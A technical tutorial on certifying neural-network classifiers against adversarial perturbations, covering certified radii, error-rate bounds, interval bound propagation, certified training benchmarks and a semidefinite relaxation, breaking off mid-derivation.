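# Certified robustness of neural networks: guaranteed error bounds and the budgets at which a target rate holds

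## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and the two ways to state it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, can alter a trained machine-learning model's decision on that input. Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify. Such a network takes in a list of numbers, for example the brightness of every pixel in an image, computes a score for each possible class and returns the class with the highest score. A detector is a classifier with two classes, "flag" and "pass". Examples include malware scanners, filters for harmful requests and watermark tests for images.

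The need for such proofs became clear in 2013, when Battista Biggio and colleagues, and independently Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and an altered input that fools the model is called an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size seldom causes these failures, but an attacker finds them by searching for the worst direction. Good results on ordinary or noisy test data are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

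### What the attacker may do

Every certificate depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The maximum size of the change is the perturbation budget, ε, which is measured using a distance. Chen and Liu (2022) list the common distances in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature (for an image, any pixel value), L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of features changed. For text and program files, it makes more sense to count the characters, tokens or bytes that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

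A budget is meaningful only if the distance is specified. In a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker who shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1 stays within an L∞ budget of 0.1 but moves the image by 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. An attacker who turns one black pixel white moves the image by exactly 1 in each of the four distances.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) points out that a perturbation is never larger in L∞ than in L2, and never larger in L2 than in L1. A proof that covers all L∞ perturbations up to ε therefore also covers all L2 and L1 perturbations up to ε. Converting in the other direction shrinks the guarantee. On the digit image, an L2 guarantee of 1 implies an L∞ guarantee of only 1/28, about 0.036, because changing every pixel by that much gives a perturbation of L2 size 1.

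Most certificates assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker found it, so a white-box guarantee also holds against a black-box attacker.

A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside its budget. A slight rotation of an image can be a large change in L2 norm and still look harmless to a person. Göpfert and colleagues treat norms as a rough stand-in for human perception at best, since the same change can be obvious in one image and invisible in another.

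### Attacks and certificates work from opposite sides

An evaluator can measure a model's robustness by attacking it with an algorithm that searches for a damaging perturbation within the budget, and counting the inputs on which the attack succeeds. Each success produces an actual adversarial example, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, since a better search might have found one. The error rate under known attacks is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, the rate that the best possible attacker would reach.

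A network that resists one attack can still fail against a stronger one. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) generated adversarial examples for a digit classifier with an established search method, then trained the network further on those examples. The retrained network looked more robust than the original when they measured it with the same search method, but not when they used their own, more accurate method, so it had learned to resist only the first algorithm. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, describe two other defences, defensive distillation and an early form of adversarial training, that withstood the attacks available at the time but later failed against stronger ones.

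Evaluators now run several attacks together and keep the best result for each input. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembles such ensembles from a large pool of attacks and shows that allowing more queries to the model tightens the robustness estimate. The estimate is still relative to the pool, so an attack outside it could do better, and nobody can tell from the attack results alone by how much.

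A certificate covers all perturbations within ε at once, typically by bounding how far the network's scores can move, and so gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. In an early example, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small digit classifier that misclassifies 4.2% of unaltered test images, and proved that no attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can raise its error above 35%. The true worst-case error lies between the error that the best known attack achieves and the certified figure, so there may be no attack that reaches 35%.

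Such a bound is useful only if the method behind it is sound, meaning it never certifies an input whose prediction an allowed attack can change. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) includes soundness in its definition of verification. It also allows a probabilistic version, in which the method may wrongly certify a vulnerable input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Completeness is harder. Given enough time, a complete method certifies every robust input, so any input it then fails to certify has an adversarial example. If an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the bound may have been too loose.

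Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so all known methods can need a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Approximation is also hard in general. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the distance that a complete method would. Fast certifiers can still do well on particular networks, especially those trained with the certifier in mind, but no general theorem guarantees this.

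### Two questions about one input

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) separates two questions. The first is whether, for a given budget ε, one can prove that the decision on an input stays the same under every perturbation within that budget. A program that addresses this question is called a verifier. It returns "robust" or "unknown", and a complete verifier returns a counterexample if the decision can change. The second question is for which ε this can be proved on a given input. The answer is a number that most papers call the certified radius, a distance around the input within which the decision provably does not change.

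Either answer can be used to find the other. Comparing a certified radius with ε settles the fixed-budget question. With only a verifier, one can run it at a series of budgets to narrow in on the largest one it accepts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes binary search as the standard way to do this.

For one kind of model both questions have an exact answer on paper. A linear classifier computes a single score, s = w·x + b, where x is the input, w a list of weights and b a constant, and flags the input if s is positive. Suppose it flags x, and the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The most damaging move lowers every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Feature i then costs the score ε|wᵢ|, and all the features together cost it ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute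 weights. No allowed move does more harm. The input stays flagged as long as s is greater than ε‖w‖₁, so its L∞ radius is

r = s / ‖w‖₁.

Göpfert and colleagues give the matching formulas for the other distances. The radius is s divided by the Euclidean length of w for an L2 budget, and s divided by the largest absolute weight for an L1 budget. With weights 3 and −4 and a score of 2, the radius is 2/7 (about 0.29) in L∞, 2/5 in L2 and 2/4 in L1. The L1 attacker does best by changing only the second feature, where each unit of change moves the score by 4.

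In this case the certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful attack. If the features have to stay in a fixed range, as pixel values do, the attacker may be unable to make the full move, and the formula is then a safe underestimate. A deep ReLU network is only piecewise linear. Its effective weights change from one region of the input space to the next, and a perturbation can cross many regions. Its certified radius therefore has to come from bounds, exhaustive search or averaging over random noise, and it usually falls short of the true distance to the decision boundary.

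How easily a classifier can be certified is separate from how robust it is. Brau and colleagues observe that a linear classifier whose scores all lie close to zero has exact certificates but tiny radii. A network trained to resist attacks may be very hard to fool yet impractical to certify.

### From radii to an error bound, and back

An operator seldom cares about a single input. For a detector the figure of interest is the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of inputs that should be flagged but are not. Take n test inputs that should all be flagged and compute a certified radius rᵢ for each. Inputs that the detector misses even without an attack get radius 0, the convention of Zhai, Dan and colleagues in *MACER* (2020). Now let an attacker spend up to ε on every one of the inputs. Those with a radius of at least ε stay flagged for certain. Those with a smaller radius might slip through,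 and a guarantee has to count them as lost. The FNR under any attack within a positive budget ε is therefore at most

U(ε) = (number of inputs with rᵢ < ε) / n.

At ε = 0 the bound equals the ordinary FNR, since inputs the model already misses count as errors at every budget. For classifiers in general, Zhai and colleagues call this quantity the certified robust error, usually shortened to "certified error at ε". Many papers report its complement, certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

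The other form of certificate starts from a target rate β, say 20%, and gives the guaranteed budget for that target, which is the largest ε with U(ε) ≤ β. Let r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ be the radii in ascending order, and let k be the number of misses allowed at the target rate, βn rounded down. U(ε) stays within β as long as at most k of the radii lie below ε, that is, as long as rₖ₊₁ ≥ ε. The guaranteed budget is therefore rₖ₊₁, a quantile of the certified radii. Once the radii have been computed for one form, sorting them gives the other.

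For example, suppose ten inputs should all be flagged and their certified radii are 0 (already missed), 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

| Budget ε | Inputs with a radius below ε | U(ε), the most the FNR can be |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| above 0.1, up to 0.2 | 2 | 20% |
| above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 4 | 40% |
| above 0.3, up to 0.4 | 5 | 50% |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 6 | 60% |
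| above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 7 | 70% |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 8 | 80% |
| above 0.8, up to 1.0 | 9 | 90% |
| above 1.0 | 10 | 100% |

At ε = 0.25, four radii are smaller than ε, so the FNR is at most 40%. A target of 20% allows two misses, so the guaranteed budget is the third-smallest radius, 0.2. A target of 30% allows three misses but gives the same budget, because the third- and fourth-smallest radii are equal. For any target below 10% there is no guaranteed budget, because the detector misses one input in ten even without an attack.

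The average of the ten radii is 0.41, but at ε = 0.41 the bound on the FNR is already 60%, so the average is a poor guide to the typical level of protection. Such averages are common in the literature (Zhai and colleagues use them to compare training methods). They are adequate for ranking methods, but they can't be converted into a statement about an error rate.

Both forms describe the detector and the certifier together. Suppose a tighter method of proof raises the two radii of 0.2 to 0.3. The detector is the same program as before, yet its bound at ε = 0.25 drops from 40% to 20%, and its guaranteed budget for a target of 20% rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Attack results can close the gap from below. Say that at ε = 0.25 an attack gets the input with radius 0.1 and one of the two with radius 0.2 past the original detector. With the input already missed that makes three, so the true worst-case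 FNR on these ten inputs is either 30% or 40%. (Whether the figure carries over to inputs outside the test set is a statistical matter that the proof leaves open.)

Researchers have treated error as a function of the budget since about the time they first tried to measure robustness. Bastani and colleagues defined the "adversarial frequency" at ε as the probability that the nearest adversarial example lies within ε of a random input, and Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting the whole curve. Comparing two models at a single budget can mislead because their curves may cross.

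Göpfert and colleagues plot the curves for two linear classifiers from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. The label to predict is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, and many others are noisy, with a mean of η times the label, where η is small. A classifier that uses only the first feature errs on a share 1 − p of inputs, both on clean data and at every L∞ budget below 1. A classifier that averages the noisy features can be far more accurate on clean data. But its weights sum to 1 and its typical score is only η, so by the linear formula its error reaches one half at ε = η, and at ε = 2η its error rate equals its clean accuracy.

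Which of the two classifiers is better depends on ε in the first form and, in the same way, on the target β in the second. If β is below 1 − p, only the averaging classifier can have a guaranteed budget, and that budget is less than η. If β is at least 1 − p, the classifier with the single strong feature has a budget just below 1.

Such reversals also occur among trained networks. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published defences at budgets other than the one used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. On the larger ImageNet collection, all ten moved by at least two places under L∞. The error curves behind these rankings are estimated from attacks, but certified curves can cross for the same reason. A certified error at one ε, or a guaranteed budget for one β, is one point on a curve,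 so a buyer with a different ε or β needs a different point.

### Three misreadings

The guaranteed budget is a lower bound on the budget an attacker needs. In the ten-input case, an attacker needs more than 0.2 to push the FNR above 20%, but we can't tell from the certificate whether 0.21 would be enough. With a loose certifier, the real threshold could be several times higher. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack pushes the FNR above 20% at ε = 0.5, then 0.5 is enough, though perhaps more than necessary. Together, the two results place the real threshold between 0.2 and 0.5.

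It is also a mistake to treat a certified prediction as correct, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the model is used, which would make the model unnecessary.

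This also affects the arithmetic. Suppose the detector's "pass" decision on the one input it already misses is provably unchanged up to a distance of 0.7. Entering 0.7 in the list instead of 0 would leave only three radii below 0.25 and give a bound of 30%, when the correct figure is 40%. Published curves differ in how they treat inputs that are already misclassified. Göpfert and colleagues define both a robustness curve, which counts errors and so starts at the ordinary error rate, and a margin curve, which counts changes of decision and so starts at zero.

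A certified FNR means little without the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. A detector that flags every input is useless, even though its FNR is zero at every budget and its guaranteed budget is unlimited for every target. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own definition in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They call a detector of adversarial examples certified at budget ε if it flags every perturbed input within ε that changes the classifier's decision. A detector that flags every input meets this definition, with an FPR of 100%.

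Less extreme detectors also reject clean inputs. One rule in Zhang and colleagues' comparison flags any input whose own certified radius is below ε. It catches every successful attack within the budget, because an altered input with a radius of ε or more would receive the same decision as the original, which lies within ε of it. But the rule also flags every clean input with a radius below ε. On CIFAR-10, with SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its scores can change, they measured a detection rate of 100% at all four budgets they tried. The rule rejected 22% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 59% at 0.3, 86% at 0.5 and 100% at 1.0.

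## Interval bounds: checking and training an image classifier at a fixed budget

A simple formula gives the worst allowed perturbation for a linear classifier. A deep network has no such formula, but each of its layers is simple, so a certifier can compute bounds one layer at a time. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that does this with the least computation. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take within an L∞ budget ε, computes the range for each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer up to the class scores.

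Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used interval bounds to train image classifiers as well as check them. Most later work on training networks for certification against L∞ attacks builds on their method.

### From pixel ranges to a worst-case margin

A linear layer turns its inputs x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. Write the input ranges as a list of centres μ and a list of radii r. At the first layer, μ is the image itself and every entry of r is ε. The centres and radii of the outputs are

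μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. For a single unit in the first layer this is the same calculation as for the linear classifier, and it is exact. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the range: the range from l to u becomes the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

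The output layer gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. The certifier compares the correct class's lower bound with the upper bound of every other class. If the lower bound is higher than all of them, the worst-case margin is positive and no perturbation within ε can change the decision. Gowal and colleagues tighten this test slightly by bounding the difference between two class scores directly instead of subtracting two separate bounds. They can do this because the difference is itself a linear function of the last hidden layer. A hidden unit that raises both scores by the same amount then cancels out.

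### A network with two hidden units

A small detector shows where the method loses precision. It has two inputs and flags an input if the score is positive:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4

At the input (0.5, 0.2), the two units have values 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is 0.5. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the ranges are as follows.

| Quantity | Value at the input | Range from intervals | True range |
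|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| score | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The interval bound on the score is 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.1, which is positive, so the input is certified at this budget. The true minimum is higher, at 0.3. The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are each exact, and the error enters only when the last step combines them. No input gives both h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.4, because the first requires x₁ = 0.4 and the second requires x₁ = 0.6. The bound still allows this combination because separate intervals don't show that the two units share their inputs.

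Both ReLU inputs stay nonnegative within this budget, so the exact answer is easy to find. The score is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + 0.4 = 0.9 − 2x₂. Changing x₁ has no effect, so the attacker's best move is to raise x₂ to 0.3.

At other budgets, the true minimum is 0.5 − 2ε, and the interval bound is 0.5 − 4ε up to ε = 0.15, where the lower end of h₁ reaches zero. The interval bound reaches zero at ε = 0.125 and the true minimum at ε = 0.25, where the input (0.5, 0.45) has a score of zero, so the certified radius is half the true one. At ε = 0.2 the interval test returns "unknown", although no attack within that budget can succeed.

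The looseness of the bound depends on how the network computes its score. A detector with a single hidden unit, score = 0.9 − 2·ReLU(x₂), gives the same scores as the earlier network everywhere within 0.1 of this input, but its interval bound, 0.5 − 2ε, is exact. So two networks can make the same decisions while one is much easier to certify, and training can favour that one.

### Training on the worst case

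Gowal and colleagues put the interval bound into the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores at ε).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class too low a probability, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The worst-case term falls if the margin on the clean image grows or the ranges get narrower. Since radii grow with |W|, large weights that cancel each other still widen the ranges and raise this term. In the two-unit network, the weights on x₁ cancel in the score but account for half of the interval's width.

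Training at the full budget from the start fails because the ranges in an untrained network widen so much from layer to layer that the worst-case scores give little guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lower κ and raise ε to its final value. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they raised ε over 10,000 of the 60,000 training steps. Without this gradual increase, none of their networks for ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the accuracy of answering "1" for every image.

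To see how tight the bounds were after training, they re-checked the networks with an exact solver, counting any image it could not settle in time as an error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified error was 8.21% with intervals alone and 8.05% with the solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a stored image), the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was larger at ε = 2/255, with 55.88% against 49.98%. Training with a smaller budget does less to keep the network's ranges narrow.

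In 2018, interval training lowered the best certified error from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at 0.1, from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It did not set a record on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Eric Wong and colleagues had already reached 46.11% with a tighter and much slower bound. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) also treats this setting as a special case, in which training on linear bounds beat the interval methods of the time.

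Surprisingly, interval bounds usually train the best networks even though they are the loosest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to smoothness. Interval bounds change relatively gradually as the weights change, while tighter bounds can jump, which makes them harder for gradient-based training to follow. Tight bounds are still valuable for checking the finished network, because its weights are no longer being optimised.

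### What certification costs on clean images

Gowal and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 16.66% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Their interval-trained networks misclassified 29.84% when trained for a budget of 2/255 and 50.51% when trained for 8/255. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, interval training raised the clean error from 48.84% to 84.04% and gave a certified error of 93.87% at 1/255. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.9%, so the guarantee is better than chance but of little practical use.

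Part of the loss would occur under any robust training, since some features that help on clean images are too weak to survive an attack. The averaging classifier in the previous section relied on such features. The rest comes from the bound, because a network that needs narrow ranges can't freely use large weights that cancel, even where the resulting function is robust. Gowal and colleagues found that most of the first-layer weights in their networks were close to zero, and inferred that interval training strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent.

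*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) studies this restriction using "propagation tightness", the true width of the output range divided by the interval width, with the network treated as locally linear. The two-unit network has a tightness of 0.5, and its one-unit replacement has a tightness of 1. At small budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. At large budgets, the relation was much less clear, and loosening the restriction in the wrong way could reduce certified accuracy.

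### Mixing attacks with intervals

The alternative is adversarial training, which replaces the worst-case bound with the loss on an attacked image. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. Networks trained this way have higher clean accuracy and resist known attacks well, but existing verifiers can't certify them. Mao and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 2/255 that had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under strong attacks. Given 1,000 seconds per image, their verifier certified none of the first ten test images.

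An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and intervals overestimate it, so newer methods combine the two. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR runs an attack, then propagates intervals from a small box around the image the attack found instead of from the whole budget. TAPS uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the later ones. None of these losses is a true upper bound, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier produces them after training.

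Networks trained with mixed losses are harder to verify, however. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published CIFAR-10 results for one such loss, MTL-IBP, with both a fast incomplete verifier and a slow complete one. At a budget of 2/255, the fast verifier certified 51.35% of test images and the slow one 63.24%. At 8/255, they certified 34.64% and 35.44%. Much of the success of mixed losses at small budgets therefore depends on evaluating them with branch-and-bound verifiers.

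### The controlled comparison

Published comparisons were unreliable because each group used its own training schedule, verifier and amount of tuning. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, with the same seven-layer network and the same verifier. They also corrected batch-normalisation errors in earlier code and tuned every method systematically. Almost all the methods improved on their published certified accuracy, and plain interval training performed about as well as newer methods at large budgets. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the published certified errors had been 6.90% for interval training and 6.38% for the best newer method. In CTBench they were 6.20% and 6.05%.

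The six certified networks compared on MNIST also tended to fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images were not certified for any of them. If the failures had been independent, there would have been practically no such images. Even picking the best of the six networks for each image would give a certified error of 4.52%, so none of these methods could guarantee a 4% target at that budget.

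Two lines of work in 2026 improved the figures further. One is distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, here an adversarially trained network that is accurate but impossible to certify in practice. De Palma trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, attacks the student and penalises differences between its probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean one. It also adds the interval loss with a small weight. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target margin, which Melis and colleagues suggest makes the loss smoother.

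The other advance came from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched all the training settings of older methods for the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and budget ε | Ordinary training, clean only | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | IBP, Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues |
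|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.94 / 97.77 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.37 | – | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.34 / 91.95 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.73 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 70.16 / 50.02 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 49.49 / 32.04 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
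| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | – | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

AD-CERT leads narrowly on four of the five rows. On the two colour-photograph sets, its certified accuracy is on average 0.37 points above the best earlier result that Melis and colleagues list for ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues found that changing only the random seed between training runs can produce a standard deviation of half a point. On TinyImageNet, better tuning of MTL-IBP gained almost three points, far more than distillation did.

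The two distillation methods are also hard to rank. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma reports 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues ran that method with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, they got a certified accuracy of 59.80%. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse for every method. Each certificate remains valid, but the average is a less reliable guide to results on new images.

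Between 2018 and 2026, the best certified accuracy of interval-based training on CIFAR-10 rose by 15 points at a budget of 2/255 but by less than 4 points at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that, at 8/255, well-tuned plain interval training is still among the best interval-based methods. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better at that budget, with 40.39% certified accuracy. The AD-CERT student for 8/255 has almost 20 points less clean accuracy than its teacher, compared with 9.5 points less for the 2/255 student.

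Looser bounds are one likely reason. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) examines a tighter bound than intervals under L2 attacks and reports that certified training falls further behind adversarial training as the budget grows. The gap widened even on artificial data and persisted with a larger training sample.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that such methods require changes to training, restrict the choice of architecture and need more computation as models grow. The interval pass takes little computation, so for interval training the first two objections matter more than the third.

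### When the target rate comes first

All the results above use an ε fixed before training starts. An operator who starts from a target error rate doesn't yet know which ε to train for, and the choice matters because the loss includes the worst case at only one ε.

The certified error can't fall below the clean error, which training has already raised, even when the test budget is smaller than the training budget. If the test budget is larger, the ranges keep widening, and training did nothing to keep the margins larger than these wider ranges. Researchers therefore often train with a somewhat larger budget than the one they test at. On MNIST, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* trains at 0.2 for a test budget of 0.1 and at 0.4 for one of 0.3.

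The AD-CERT network trained on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 2/255 has a certified error of 34.92% at that budget. The one trained for 8/255 has a certified error of 64.16% at 8/255 and misclassifies 46.31% of images without any attack. If the target error is 40%, the first network has a guaranteed budget of at least 2/255, while the second has none because its error exceeds the target even without an attack. If the target is 65%, the second network has a guaranteed budget of at least 8/255, while the published figures for the first establish only 2/255.

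The MNIST results of Gowal and colleagues show the same effect on a smaller scale. Their network trained for a budget of 0.4 has a clean error of 1.66% and certified errors of 4.48% at 0.2, 8.05% at 0.3 and 14.88% at 0.4. Its guaranteed budget for a target of 10% is at least 0.3 but below 0.4. It has no guaranteed budget for a target of 1.5%, because its clean error is already higher than that. Their network trained for 0.2 has a clean error of 1.06%, so it could have a small guaranteed budget for the same target.

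*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) criticises the field for pursuing certified accuracy at a few large budgets while sacrificing clean accuracy and certified accuracy at smaller budgets. Its proposed method certifies more images at small budgets and fewer at the large ones that papers usually report. It would therefore rank lower at 8/255, but it could be an improvement for an operator with a strict target.

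For a fixed target error, it is sensible to train several networks for different budgets, compute each one's certified error over a range of ε, and keep the one that meets the target at the largest ε. Gowal and colleagues did most of this on MNIST, training for budgets from 0.1 to 0.4 and testing each network from 0 to 0.45. Complete verification makes the procedure slow. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were best. Intervals are nearly exact for networks trained at large budgets, so interval bounds can quickly trace most of the curve of error against ε for these networks, and the slow verifier is needed only near the budget where the error crosses the target.

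## A digit classifier's error bound, by relaxation and by exact search

Raghunathan and colleagues certified their MNIST classifier by bounding how steeply the network's scores can change, whereas an interval certifier follows the range of every unit for one image at a time. The network takes the 784 pixels of an image, has one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units and returns ten scores. Its clean error is 4.2%, and its certified error at a budget of 0.1 is 35%.

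### From the steepest slope to a semidefinite program

Take an image x of a 3 and one wrong class, say 8, and let m(x) be the score for 3 minus the score for 8. An attacker who wants the answer 8 has to push m below zero. For a linear classifier, m can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a network, the slopes of m (how fast it changes with each pixel) take the place of the weights, and they differ from image to image. But the total change in m between x and an attacked image x′ is the slope added up along the straight line between them, and no pixel moves by more than ε. Therefore

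m(x′) ≥ m(x) − ε · S,

where S is the largest sum of absolute slopes at any image within the budget.

The slopes at x alone are not enough for a proof. Some early defences made these slopes small at the training images, but the networks became sharply curved nearby. Attacks that relied on the local slope then failed, while stronger attacks still succeeded.

With one hidden layer, S has a structure that helps. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when its input is negative. Call this slope sⱼ for unit j. If Wⱼᵢ is the weight from pixel i to unit j, and vⱼ is the weight of unit j in m, then the slope of m in pixel i is the sum of sⱼvⱼWⱼᵢ over all units. It is hard to work out which combinations of active and inactive units occur within the budget, so Raghunathan and colleagues let every sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1. They also write the sum of absolute slopes as a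 maximum over numbers tᵢ between −1 and 1, one for the direction in which the attacker pushes each pixel. S is then at most

G = max Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ Wⱼᵢ vⱼ sⱼ.

This is a quadratic program because it multiplies the unknowns in pairs. It closely resembles max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a good approximation for max-cut, and the same idea works here.

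We first rescale each sⱼ to run from −1 to 1, then put the constant 1, all the tᵢ and all the sⱼ into one list y, which has D = 1 + 784 + 500 = 1,285 entries. The quantity to maximise becomes ¼ Σ Mₖₗ yₖ yₗ, where the matrix M contains only network weights. It depends on y only through the products yₖyₗ, which we collect in a matrix P. Every such P has diagonal entries of at most 1, no negative eigenvalues, and rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a standard solver can find its global maximum. Since the program maximises over a larger set of matrices, its maximum is at least G and the bound stays valid.

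The two-unit detector from the previous section shows how much certified radius each step loses. Its slopes are s₁ − s₂ in the first input and −(s₁ + s₂) in the second, so the sum of their absolute values is at most 2. The score at the input (0.5, 0.2) is 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.5/2 = 0.25, equal to the true radius. Dropping the rank condition amounts to replacing each number in y with a vector of length at most one, and each product with a dot product. Unlike the numbers they replace, the vectors for t₁ and t₂ can be perpendicular, so the maximum rises from 2 to 1 + √2, about 2.41. The certified radius shrinks to 0.207, still well above the 0.125 from intervals.

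The semidefinite bound depends on the weights but not on the image, so Raghunathan and colleagues need to solve it only once for each of the 45 pairs of digits, at about ten minutes each. To find an image's certified radius, they divide its margin over each of the nine wrong classes by the slope bound for that pair and take the smallest result. These radii give both forms of certificate. The drawback is that every image gets the same worst-case slope, even if very few units can switch on or off near it.

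### Why an unfinished optimisation still gives a proof

A solver that stopped early while maximising over P would return too low a value, and that would prove nothing. Every semidefinite program has a companion, its dual, that approaches the same value from above. Here it takes one line to derive. For any list c of D numbers and any allowed P,

Σ Mₖₗ Pₖₗ ≤ D · λ⁺ + Σ max(cₖ, 0),

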